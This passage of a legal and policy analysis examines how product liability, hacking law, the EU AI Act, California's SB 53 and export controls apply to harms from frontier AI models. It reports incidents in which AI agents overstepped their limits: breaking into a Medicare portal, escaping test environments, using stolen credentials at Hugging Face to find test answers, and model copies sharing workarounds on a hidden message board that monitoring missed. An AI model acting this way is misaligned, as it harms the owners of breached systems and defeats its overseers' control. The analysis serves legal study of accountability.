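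Goodwin's *House Passes 10-Year Federal Moratorium on State AI Regulation* (2025) estimated that the ban would override existing AI laws in five states and affect more than 1,000 pending bills. The Senate replaced the ban with a condition on federal broadband money, then voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove the provision.

### Harms outside the definition

Automated-decision rules suit harms in which a model judges a person unfairly and the person loses something as a result. The rules can expose a biased ranking, correct a mistake in someone's record, or require a human to review a refusal. The person affected knows that something has happened but often not why, and the notices in Colorado and California are meant to explain the reason.

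Loss of control need not involve a decision about a person. In the AI Security Institute's tests, agents took unsanctioned action against real systems, and no one was deciding whether to hire or insure anybody. Colorado's 2026 definition requires output "concerning an individual", and an agent that copied its own weights to an outside server would produce none. The GDPR, Colorado's 2026 law and California's privacy rules all require the processing of personal data, and the agent might not process any. New York's law would not apply because no one was hiring, and Colorado's 2024 Act would not have applied because the agent made no consequential decision about a person.

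Weapons misuse falls outside these laws for a similar reason. If a chatbot explains to someone how to make a pathogen more transmissible, it makes no decision about the people who later fall ill. The user does, but not of a kind that these laws regulate. Lowering the threshold from "replace" to "assist", or moving duties from employers to developers, would not bring this misuse within the laws, because the definition would still require a decision about a person. Removing that requirement would turn an automated-decision law into a general law on AI models, which would need to set out which models are dangerous and what their developers should do.

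Colorado's definition of meaningful human review may still be useful for overseeing frontier models. It requires a trained person who has the authority to override the system, looks at the primary evidence and does not defer to the output by default. A developer whose staff approve the actions of AI agents could adopt the same standard, and a future safety law could copy it. In Colorado, though, the review happens only after a rejected applicant asks for it. That works for reconsidering a job application, but it is too late to stop an agent that has already acted.

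## Product liability and hacking laws applied to harm done by models

People harmed when an AI agent breaks into another organisation's computers, or when a chatbot encourages a teenager's suicide, have to rely on older law, because the rules on automated decisions cover neither case. Product liability, which judges developed for physical goods, lets an injured person claim against a manufacturer. Hacking statutes punish people who enter a computer without permission, and legislators wrote them with human intruders in mind.

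### Why "product" left out software

Most injury claims in the United States require the victim to show that the defendant was negligent, meaning less careful than a reasonable person would have been. Since the 1960s, courts have made an exception for defective products, holding the manufacturer strictly liable for the injuries they cause, however careful it was. Judges reasoned that buyers cannot inspect the factory and that manufacturers can spread the cost of injuries across their prices.

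Courts confined the exception to tangible goods. Services, such as a surgeon's or an accountant's, remained subject to negligence law. Software was hard to classify because a disc in a box looks like a good, while a program that runs on somebody else's computer looks like a service. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* describes courts as traditionally hesitant to treat software as a product.

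Judges also wanted to protect ideas. In 1991 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard a claim by two people who needed liver transplants after relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* and eating a poisonous species. The court refused to hold the publisher strictly liable, because product law covered the physical book but not the ideas in it. It distinguished the book from pilots' navigation charts, which other courts had treated as products and which it likened to a compass. It suggested that software that fails to do what its designers intended might also count as a product. A chatbot resembles both the book and such software, because its output is text and it is a program that can malfunction.

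### Chatbot suits in American courts

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with characters on Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented personalities. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, and Google. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case proceed. According to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product*, the judge treated the app as a product so long as the defect lay in its design rather than in the ideas or expressions within it. A missing age check is plainly a matter of design, but the wording of a particular reply is harder to classify because the training that produced it is also a design choice.

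The judge also let Garcia pursue Google as the alleged maker of a component. This matters for frontier model developers because they often supply the model to another company that sells the product.

Other judges need not follow the ruling, and the case ended before a jury could decide whether the app was defective or an appeal court could decide whether it was a product. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and with parents who had sued in Colorado, New York and Texas. Mealey's *Family Settles AI Chatbot Negligence Suit Against Character Technologies* (2026) records that the judge then dismissed the case. The terms are confidential and other litigation continues, according to OpenClassActions' *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits*. In August 2025 the parents of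 Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in California. They pleaded both strict liability and negligence so that they would still have a claim if the court decided that ChatGPT was not a product.

Social media companies had already fought over whether their platforms were products. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) explains that the companies called their platforms services, while the plaintiffs attacked specific features, such as endless scrolling and weak parental controls, instead of users' posts. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* uses the verdict to argue that California should now treat such features as products. The verdict also supports the opposite conclusion, since the plaintiff won in negligence without any change to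 the definition of "product".

John McGinnis, a Northwestern University law professor quoted by JURIST, opposes strict liability for AI. He argues that courts can see the person a system has hurt but not the many it has helped, so strict liability would discourage systems that do more good than harm. The argument has some force where a developer would pay for all of the harm and collect only part of the benefit. It is weaker against a claim about a missing age check, because a company can add one without withdrawing its app.

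### The EU directive

In the EU, Directive 2024/2853 adds software to the definition of a product in liability law. It replaces a 1985 law that defined a product as any movable thing, including electricity, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The recitals name AI systems as software, treat software the same whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and count the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. The directive does not cover free and open-source software unless someone supplies it commercially.

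A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court must weigh circumstances including how people will foreseeably use the product, whether it meets safety requirements such as those on cybersecurity, and the possible effects of any ability to keep learning after release.

The treatment of updates matters most for AI. Under the 1985 law, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product first went on sale, which makes sense for products that do not change after sale, such as kettles. The new directive withdraws this defence if the defect comes from a software update, or from the lack of one needed for safety, provided that updates were within the manufacturer's control.

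Suppose a company releases a chatbot in January 2027 and updates it in June, and the updated version encourages a user's delusions until the user comes to harm. The company cannot defend itself by pointing out that the January version was safe. That defense also fails if researchers showed in March how to draw dangerous advice from the chatbot and the company never fixed the fault. Releasing a better version does not by itself make the old one defective.

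Claimants also get help with proof. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, showing that a defect is likely may be enough. This helps claimants suing the developer of a model that nobody can fully explain. A company can still avoid liability if the scientific knowledge of the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, though member states may remove that defence. Developers of frontier models may use this defence often, because they sometimes discover a model's abilities only after release.

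Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or the loss of data that they did not use professionally. A company or government agency therefore cannot claim compensation under the directive when an agent enters its servers. The Commission proposed a companion directive to make fault-based claims easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

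The recitals also exclude information as such. In 2021 the EU Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that mistakenly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction, but the Court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the advice was not part of the paper it was printed on. If a chatbot gave the same advice, its developer would argue that the advice was information, while the reader would argue that the software had malfunctioned. The reader's argument seems better, since the directive covers software and producing text is most of what a chatbot does, but the Court has not ruled on this.

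### A model bill for frontier models

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published a model bill in 2026 for American states that do not want to wait for their courts. The bill, Tsalidis's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, makes a frontier model a product for all purposes of a state's product liability law, even if the developer supplies it as a service. The developer is the manufacturer unless it proves that someone else altered the model in a way it could not reasonably foresee, and that the alteration caused the harm. Routine fine-tuning by a customer does not count.

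Harmful outputs count as the model's product whether or not anyone foresaw them. This rule removes most of the exception that the Garcia ruling made for ideas and expressions, although a state law cannot remove a constitutional free-speech defence. A developer also could not defend itself by showing that its model acted autonomously or contrary to its design.

The bill tells courts to consider, alongside the usual tests for a defect:

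- whether a person could in practice have understood and stopped what the model was doing
- how well the companies involved guarded against theft and misuse
- how thoroughly the developer tested the model before release

Developers would have to keep logs, test results and incident reports for at least six years, and a court could draw conclusions against a company that failed to produce them. This would give developers a more direct reason to test carefully before anyone is hurt than ordinary product law does.

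The bill's definition of a frontier model is its weakest part. A model qualifies if it can perform tasks in at least two areas, such as language and reasoning, and could cause death, serious injury, severe psychological harm or major disruption to infrastructure when running without meaningful human control. Nearly every chatbot meets the first condition, and the teenage suicide cases suggest that a fairly modest one could meet the second. The definition of a developer mentions 10^26 operations, but anyone who controls a frontier model counts as a developer even below that figure. A broad definition does less harm in a liability law than in a licensing law, because a company pays only if a defective model has hurt somebody. Still, a small firm with a companion app would have to keep the same records as OpenAI.

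The bill does not define "harm," so a state's existing limits on what victims can recover would presumably apply. Most states do not let a business recover purely financial losses through product liability.

### What counts as hacking

The main American hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which Congress passed in 1984 and expanded in 1986 and 1996. Its broadest provision punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, or exceeds authorised access, and so obtains information. The law now covers practically any computer connected to the internet. Victims can also sue if they lose at least $5,000 in a year, including what they spend investigating the intrusion.

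Courts have narrowed "without authorisation" over time. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that a police sergeant who searched a licence-plate database for money had not exceeded authorised access, because the database was open to him. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit held that collecting public web pages is probably not access without authorisation, since nobody needs permission to view them. But a website's owner can withdraw permission from a particular company. Facebook did this in 2008 with a letter to Power Ventures, a service that used Facebook members' accounts with their consent, and Power Ventures broke the law by continuing after that.

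In 1986 Congress raised the mental state required by the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act from "knowingly" to "intentionally" because it did not want to punish people who accessed someone else's files by accident. Some parts of the Act punish reckless damage, but only if the access was intentional.

Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a person can be convicted for what a program does even after losing control of it. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a worm that spread across the early internet by exploiting security holes and guessing passwords. It copied itself far faster than he expected and crashed thousands of machines. An appeals court upheld his conviction because he had intended the worm to enter computers without permission, and held that prosecutors did not have to prove he intended the damage. This reasoning is harder to apply to AI agents, because the developer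 may not have intended the entry either.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet with an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop for its user. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to click. Amazon told Perplexity to keep its agents out of the Amazon store, and Perplexity declined to label the Assistant in a way that would have let Amazon block it. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) recounts that in March 2026 a district judge, relying on the Power Ventures ruling, barred Perplexity from using its agents on Amazon's systems and ordered it to destroy the data the agents had collected. The appeals court suspended that order while it heard the case.

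At the hearing in June, Judge John Hinderaker said the law was "not really built" to consider AI and asked whether an AI agent ever has intent, according to a report on Stockopedia. The court avoided that question. On 4 August, in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026), the Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction on the ground that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers. The statute punishes "whoever" gains access, which means a person or a company. The Assistant was a tool used by the shopper, whose own browser communicated with Amazon.

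The judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real ambiguity in a criminal law in the defendant's favour. They worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary shoppers criminals for helping Perplexity get in. The Supreme Court showed similar caution in *McBoyle*.

The ruling is narrow. It does not decide whether Perplexity had authorisation, whether a developer with more control over its agent would be the one gaining access, or whether Perplexity might be liable in tort. In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), the lawyer Kieran McCarthy welcomes the ruling as a better precedent than the one it replaced. In comments on the same post, the law professor Eric Goldman expects courts to look more closely at what providers do for their users. He also expects inconsistent judgments and high costs until courts settle how much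 a provider must do to become the legal actor, and asks whether Amazon could now pursue the shoppers instead.

### When nobody asked for the break-in

In the other incidents of 2026, the agent entered a system or exploited a flaw in it, though the person running the agent had not asked it to.

| Incident | Who ran the agent | What they wanted | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian gym | A gym member | A place in a full class | Used a security flaw to cancel a stranger's booking |
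| Medicare portal | OpenAI | Research on medical spending | Broke into a government server and retrieved non-public data |
| Hugging Face | OpenAI | Completion of a task in a test | Left the test environment and used stolen credentials to get information for the task |
| Three unnamed organisations | Anthropic, with a testing partner | Completion of tests that should have been sealed off from the internet | Reached the internet and entered the organisations' systems |

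Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) describes the gym case as Australia's first known autonomous AI hack. The Medicare breach had happened weeks before that report, but OpenAI had not yet disclosed it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. Early on 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of a public model tried to get non-public medical data from a government institute and failed. It then turned to a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. According to OpenAI, the agent found a way to run commands on the server, read parts of internal program files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

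OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs. On 10 September it emailed a public inbox for security tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Staff there noticed the email the next afternoon, and the prime minister's office did not learn of it for nine days.

The Perplexity ruling gives OpenAI little protection in the Medicare and Hugging Face cases. If the person who uses a tool is the one who gains access, then OpenAI gained access in those cases because it was the user, though its intent is harder to prove.

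The model's intent does not count, because the law does not treat it as a person. Ahmed Ghappour, a lawyer with long experience of hacking cases, made this point to TechCrunch, according to 凤凰网科技's Chinese summary, *美媒：OpenAI等模型接连失控发动攻击，谁该承担法律责任* (2026). An American company can be guilty through an employee's intent, but whoever set the Medicare task apparently wanted only spending figures. Prosecutors might argue that a developer intends break-ins if it keeps running agents known to commit them. Criminal law often treats near-certainty as intent, but a few break-ins among billions of runs do not make a break-in nearly certain in any given run.

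Sparke Helmore's *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access* reports that in Anthropic's case, the testers misunderstood whether the model could reach the internet. If their prompt told the model to break into a system, they intended an intrusion, but only into a target they believed they were allowed to attack.

Australian law has the same gap. Sparke Helmore points out that the Criminal Code requires proof that a person intended to cause the unauthorised access, which is difficult to show if a model acted outside its parameters. The Code attributes the acts of employees, officers and agents to their company, and lets prosecutors prove the company's intent by showing that its culture tolerated lawbreaking. But an "agent" in this sense is a person or company authorised to act for another. A court would have to give the word a new meaning to include the software that the industry now calls an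 agent, and it probably would not do so in a criminal case.

### Whether negligence and agency law are enough

Some lawyers think the search for intent is a distraction. In 2006 the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law judges often follow, said that a computer program cannot be a legal agent and is only an instrument of whoever uses it. On this view, if the program malfunctions unexpectedly, the user is in the same position as with any other faulty instrument. A Canadian tribunal reached a similar result in 2024, after Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after flying. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to pay about C$800 for negligent misrepresentation.

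On this view, the Medicare breach was a failure of OpenAI's precautions, much as Luccioni and LaCroix describe the Hugging Face incident. A court would ask whether a careful developer would have let an agent without safeguards reach the internet. That question gets easier to answer with each disclosure, because a company that has read about July's incidents can hardly call the next one unforeseeable. In *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, an Associated Press report (Tucker, 2026), Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, compares the developer to a tiger's owner who left its cage unlocked. The law on tigers is stricter, since the owner of a wild animal is generally liable for the harm it does even if the cage was locked.

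In an interview with Marcus (2026, *Can companies like OpenAI keep getting away with what they are doing*), Zephyr Teachout, a law professor at Fordham University, objects to treating repeated evidence of lawbreaking as beyond the reach of current law. Teachout argues that prosecutors normally investigate to find evidence and do not wait for newspapers to supply it. This is a fair reply to those who rule out charges in advance, because nobody outside the companies knows what their staff expected the agents to do.

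Negligence law covers carelessness, but often not the losses that hacking causes. Courts generally refuse to compensate a stranger for purely financial loss, and a company that spends a month changing passwords and checking its servers has usually suffered no other kind. Trespass law protects computers from interference, but it requires intent and, in California, some harm to the machine or how it works. The CFAA counts the cost of an investigation as a loss, but it requires intentional access. A hacked business could therefore lose money because a developer was careless and still have no good claim. A contract may help if the two companies already deal with each other.

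The victim must also want to sue. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told CNN that he did not want to, though he thinks the law should treat such incidents as illegal and hold companies responsible. The Medicare breach showed that an agent could get into a government server without being asked to, but it did so little direct damage that a successful claim would have recovered little money.

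Legislators have begun to propose ways around the problem of intent. Mills (2026), in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law*, reports a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy that would extend the CFAA to "AI agent operators". The article misdates the Medicare breach, so its account of the bill should be treated with some caution. In Australia, a government review recommended in November that officials consider a "failure to prevent" offence (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). A company would commit it if a model it had developed engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Australia already has such an offence for foreign bribery, under which prosecutors need not prove that the company intended the bribe.

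This approach focuses on the precautions, where the evidence is. It still needs a definition of "harmful conduct" by a model. A broad definition could cover a chatbot that insults someone, while one that required injury or large losses might miss the Medicare breach. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese did not directly answer when journalists asked whether the June incident would have broken the proposed laws, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). OpenAI will not face criminal penalties for the incident.

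The same review recommended that the government consider compulsory reporting of AI safety incidents within a fixed time and protection for companies that disclose near misses. The government accepted all 18 recommendations and plans legislation for 2027. A reporting duty needs no proof of intent or damage. If OpenAI had been required to report the breach within 72 hours of discovering it, Australia would have learned of it about four weeks earlier. But OpenAI did not notice the breach until almost two months after the agent got into the server.

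## When the duty starts: "placing on the market" and models used inside the company

A legal duty to assess risks or report incidents can cover the right model but start too late. Under the EU AI Act, most of a developer's duties depend on "placing on the market", the moment when a company first supplies a product in the Union. Frontier developers often use a model internally for months before that. Pistillo (2025) notes in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 six months before the public did. Pistillo works at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour.

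### A term from product law

The EU has long used "placing on the market" in its safety rules for goods such as toys and machinery. A manufacturer checks that the product meets the rules, attaches the CE mark and may then sell it. This timing suits a kettle, which cannot hurt a customer before it leaves the factory, and it leaves manufacturers free to experiment with prototypes.

A related term, "putting into service", covers products that nobody sells. A factory that builds a machine for its own production line never places it on the market, but it must still meet the safety rules when it starts using the machine.

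The Commission based its 2021 proposal for the AI Act on this body of law, and both terms came with it. Article 3 of the Act defines them roughly as follows:

- **Placing on the market** means making an AI system or a general-purpose AI model available on the Union market for the first time, in the course of a commercial activity. It makes no difference whether anyone pays.
- **Putting into service** means supplying an AI system for its first use, either to a customer or "for own use in the Union", for its intended purpose.

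The definition of "putting into service" does not mention general-purpose models, which legislators added to the bill after ChatGPT appeared. A company that builds an AI system for its own staff can come under the Act by using it. But read literally, the Act covers a company that builds a general-purpose model only if the company supplies the model to the market.

A duty that starts when a model is placed on the market fits frontier models poorly, because some of the dangers arise inside the company. A thief can steal the weights of an unreleased model. The developer may also use its strongest model to design and train the next one, and Pistillo cites the worry that this could speed up progress until people can no longer understand or control the results.

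Placing a model on the market can also start the duties for people who pose little danger. According to *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025), academics who publish a model alongside a paper, on a site such as GitHub or Hugging Face, may face the same obligations as Meta or Google. This is somewhat overstated, because most academic models are too small or too specialised to count as general-purpose. Still, a doctoral student who uploads a model has placed it on the market, while a company that keeps a far more powerful model to itself may not have.

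### The research exemptions

Three provisions exempt research, and they do different things.

- Article 2(6) exempts AI that a company develops and uses for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development".
- Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development work on a system or model before anyone places it on the market or puts it into service. Testing in real-world conditions is not exempt.
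- Article 3(63) excludes from the definition of a general-purpose AI model any model used for research, development or prototyping before its release.

Article 2(6) covers using AI to do research, and Article 2(8) covers research on AI. Frontier developers do both at once when, for example, a company's engineers use a finished but unreleased model to write training code for its successor. Article 2(8) exempts the work of building the successor. Whether the company's use of the finished model is also exempt depends on whether writing training code is "scientific" research.

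Pistillo thinks the exemption for models whose sole purpose is scientific research usually does not cover models used inside the company. A general-purpose model rarely has a sole purpose, and one of the Act's recitals contrasts scientific research with "product-oriented" research, which loses its exemption once a company puts the resulting system to use. Since the Act defines neither kind, Pistillo borrows from REACH, the EU's 2006 regulation on chemicals. REACH treats research as scientific if it takes place under controlled conditions and uses less than a tonne of the substance a year. It treats scaling up a production process in a pilot plant as product-oriented. By analogy, a small model that researchers train to deceive so they can study deception would be exempt, but a system that makes the company's training runs more efficient would not.

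Pistillo acknowledges that the analogy has limits. The Large Hadron Collider is plainly scientific, yet far bigger than a laboratory bench. The GDPR also describes scientific research broadly enough to include privately funded work and technological development, and a judge could use that description as easily as the one in REACH. The requirement of controlled conditions is the part of the chemicals rule most worth keeping. It explains why the law is lenient towards experiments, and it would end that leniency for an AI system that its developer had not contained.

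### What the Commission's guidance covers

The European Commission published guidelines on these terms in July 2025. Its *General FAQ*, which summarizes them, lists several ways to place a model on the market, including downloads, cloud services and building the model into an app. Internal use also counts if it is essential for providing a product or service to others, or if it affects the rights of people in the EU.

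A bank's model that decides which customers get loans would meet that test, but a model that only tidies up staff meeting notes would not. A model that writes most of the code for its developer's commercial chatbot is harder to classify. It probably counts if the company could not offer the chatbot without it, but developers will disagree about what "essential" means. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU Court of Justice can settle the question.

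The guidance is less clear about training and testing. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the EU's compute threshold, which may be long before release. The FAQ explains that if a developer disputes the classification and loses, its duties run from when the model passes the threshold. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, duties covering a model's whole lifecycle apply from the start of pre-training, the long first stage of training. Yet a recital says the duties on general-purpose models should apply once they are on the market. The Commission had promised to explain how the duties work during development, but Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) finds no significant explanation in the final text.

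These statements are consistent if the duty works partly in retrospect. A company that releases a model must have assessed its risks during training, and the Commission can ask for the evidence. But if the company never releases the model, the duty may never arise. The FAQ describes the notification as applying to models that companies intend to place on the EU market, so a developer could argue that it need not report a model meant only for its own staff.

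The EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) goes further. Signatories accept that they should assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's life, including during development before release. They also promise to continue developing or using a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. The code lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of risk. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Tech Policy Press).

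However, the code cannot add to companies' duties under the Act. It gives them a way to show that they comply with those duties. If the Act does not apply to an unreleased model, a signatory that neglected the model's risks would have broken its promise, but the Commission could not fine it for that alone.

### When a model becomes part of a system

"Own use" triggers the Act for AI systems but not for models, so it matters which of the two a company's staff are using. Sun and colleagues propose definitions that treat the interface as part of the system, which makes the answer fairly clear. Weights stored on a server are a model, but engineers who type requests into a chat window are using a system. Hardly anyone can do useful work with weights alone, so under these definitions almost all internal use would count as use of a system.

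The term "AI agent" has no legal definition, but the European Commission's AI Act help desk similarly explains that an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and count as a system, because it usually has some form of interface.

Pistillo uses this boundary to bring internal models within the Act. Recital 97 provides that when a company builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model should count as placed on the market. The argument then runs as follows:

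1. A developer gives staff in its Paris office an internal coding agent.
2. The agent is a system, and the developer has put it into service for its own use in the Union.
3. The model inside it therefore counts as placed on the market.
4. If the model poses systemic risk, the developer must evaluate it, reduce the risks, secure it and report serious incidents.

The last two steps matter most. The Act's duties for systems depend largely on what the system is for, such as hiring or marking exams, and a coding agent has none of the listed purposes. The duties that address dangerous abilities apply to models.

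A developer could reply that the same recital excludes purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service and don't affect anyone's rights, which reopens the argument over what is "essential". A recital also cannot override an article, and Article 3 requires a supply on the Union market. Pistillo uses the rule about recitals to reject a looser exemption for researchers, and a developer could use it against Recital 97. The company could also keep the agent away from its European staff, although the Act may still apply if those staff use the agent's output.

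Pistillo answers that excluding internal models would produce a strange result, because the Act would cover an in-house tool built on a narrow model but not one built on the most capable model in the world. This is a good reason to change the Act but a weaker one for a court to read "market" as including a company's internal use, since legislators had a term for own use and did not apply it to models.

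Companies have an incentive to draw the line between model and system wherever their duties are lightest. Sun and colleagues describe how Clearview AI trained a facial recognition system on up to three billion images. When regulators objected on privacy grounds, Clearview argued that its algorithm was a neutral component, separate from the database of faces. It kept operating in most of the United States but not in the EU, Canada or Australia. Sun and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences in privacy law, so the case does not show that the argument works.

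### The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The incidents of summer 2026 made the question of timing a practical one. Küsters's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, published by the think tank cep, gives the clearest account of the Hugging Face breach. It draws on a talk that two OpenAI employees gave at the Black Hat security conference in August.

OpenAI was running many copies of an unreleased model in what should have been separate tests. The copies began using an internal code-distribution tool as a shared message board, where one could post a working way around the restrictions for the others to reuse. OpenAI found the board, wiped it and closed the security holes, but a model that was still running rebuilt the board within two days. The sharing resumed and led to the break-in at Hugging Face, where the model was looking for the answers to a test. The system meant to detect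 such behaviour missed it, and the first useful clue came from an unrelated outage about two months later.

No customer ever had access to the model. Küsters concludes that the incident probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules, because Article 2(8) exempts testing before release and the duty to report serious incidents applies to models on the market.

The Commission has nevertheless pursued the matter. Until it gained enforcement powers on 2 August, it depended on companies' cooperation, and it sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June, according to The Next Web. After the summer's breaches, OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the Commission's AI Office some documents. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office thought these insufficient and sent formal requests for information.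 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told the Act's scientific panel on 9 October that the first requests covered security, including whether developers run models in environments the models cannot break out of.

Elisabetta Righini, a lawyer at Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that the Commission can fine a company just for refusing such a request or giving misleading answers. That gives the AI Office some leverage while the larger question is unresolved.

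In *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Stanciuc (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies. It has not found that either company broke the law.

### Whether the exemption covers an escape

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, thinks the Act "very clearly" does not apply to development and testing. In comments to Euronews, reproduced in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), Scannell calls it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent as put into service because it escaped a test.

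An unnamed Commission official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that it could do so if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The official thought this had happened at Hugging Face, which has EU customers. The Commission compares the event to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The official's test is sensible policy, but it is hard to find in the text. The test in Article 3 is whether a company supplied the model, and OpenAI did not supply its model to Hugging Face by failing to contain it. The comparison with a virus does not help much either, because governments directly regulate laboratories that handle dangerous viruses, with rules that apply before anything leaks.

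The Commission has at least two stronger arguments. One is that Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, and an agent loose on the internet is no longer in a simulated environment. However, the Act defines such testing as something a company does to gather data about a system's intended purpose, and an accidental escape fits that definition poorly.

The other argument depends on whether the company later released the model in the EU. If it did, the lifecycle duties also cover the period when the test went wrong, even if the break-in itself did not count as placing the model on the market. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the inquiry think the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

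It would not work for a model that stayed inside the company, and Scannell is probably right about that case. The two companies' positions could also differ. Küsters describes OpenAI's model as unreleased, but if Anthropic was testing a model that it already sold in Europe, Article 2(8) would give Anthropic little protection, because the exemption covers only activity before release.

Küsters points out that aviation handles accidents before release better, since independent investigators look into crashes on test flights as well as those of certified aircraft. He suggests the Commission could set up a channel for reporting such accidents with AI models through the code of practice, guidance or a separate mechanism. The first two would be quicker. But a company that had not signed the code could ignore them if the Act does not require a report, so binding every developer would probably require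 an amendment.

### Internal use in the American texts

The July draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines "deploy" narrowly. A developer deploys a model when it lets someone outside the company use, change or copy it, or build it into other software. Giving the model to someone mainly to develop or evaluate it does not count. California's SB 53 has nearly the same definition. So neither a company's own use of a model nor a test by an outside partner would be deployment.

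This resembles placing on the market, but the American drafters did not make every duty depend on it. Under both texts, a company becomes a frontier developer when training starts. The federal draft defines catastrophic risk to include risk from a model's "development, storage, use, or deployment". Large developers would have to review their risk assessments before deciding whether to deploy a model and before deciding whether to use it internally.

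SB 53 is already in force. In its published framework, a large developer must explain how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. It must review its safeguards before using a model "extensively" inside the company. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of internal-use risk, every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule.

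These duties don't depend on what counts as a market, but they are fairly light. SB 53 doesn't define "extensively", and the company chooses its own methods for assessing the risk. A developer that didn't assess internal use would have nothing to summarise, although it might then be violating its own framework.

California and the federal draft also treat accidents differently. In California, loss of control of a frontier model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can also count, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face breach injured nobody, and Küsters reports that concealment was not the main problem, so California's reporting duty probably would not have applied. The federal draft counts any loss of control, even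 if nobody is hurt.

| Event | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training run starts that will pass the law's compute threshold | Developer must notify the Commission, at least if it plans an EU release | Company becomes a frontier developer | Company becomes a frontier developer |
| Staff use the unreleased model for their work | Disputed | Large developers must manage the risk and send the state summaries of any assessments | Large developers must review the risk before deciding to use it |
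| Unreleased model escapes a test and breaks into another company's servers, injuring nobody | Disputed | Probably not a reportable incident | Probably a critical safety incident |
| Company sells access to the model | Full duties for the model | Developer must publish a report on the model | Counts as deployment |

The federal draft also has a gap, because it does not define "loss of control". OpenAI could stop its test runs at any time and once wiped the message board, so it might argue that it never lost control of the model and had only failed to notice what the model was doing.

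## Export control law used to switch off a model

Congress has never given the US government a general power to order a dangerous AI model off the market. In June 2026 the Commerce Department achieved the same result using export control law, which exists mainly to keep goods, software and technical knowledge away from foreign adversaries. Its order kept Anthropic's two most capable models offline for 18 days. The department acted quickly on a danger that safety laws are meant to address, but it is much less clear that the text of export law allowed the order.

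### The order and its withdrawal

On 9 June, Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two versions of a single underlying model. Mythos 5, which can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, went only to a small group of organisations that use it to defend computer systems. Fable 5 went to the public, with added filters that block requests for help with hacking. A weakness in Fable 5 worried officials because anyone who got past its filters might gain access to the abilities of Mythos 5.

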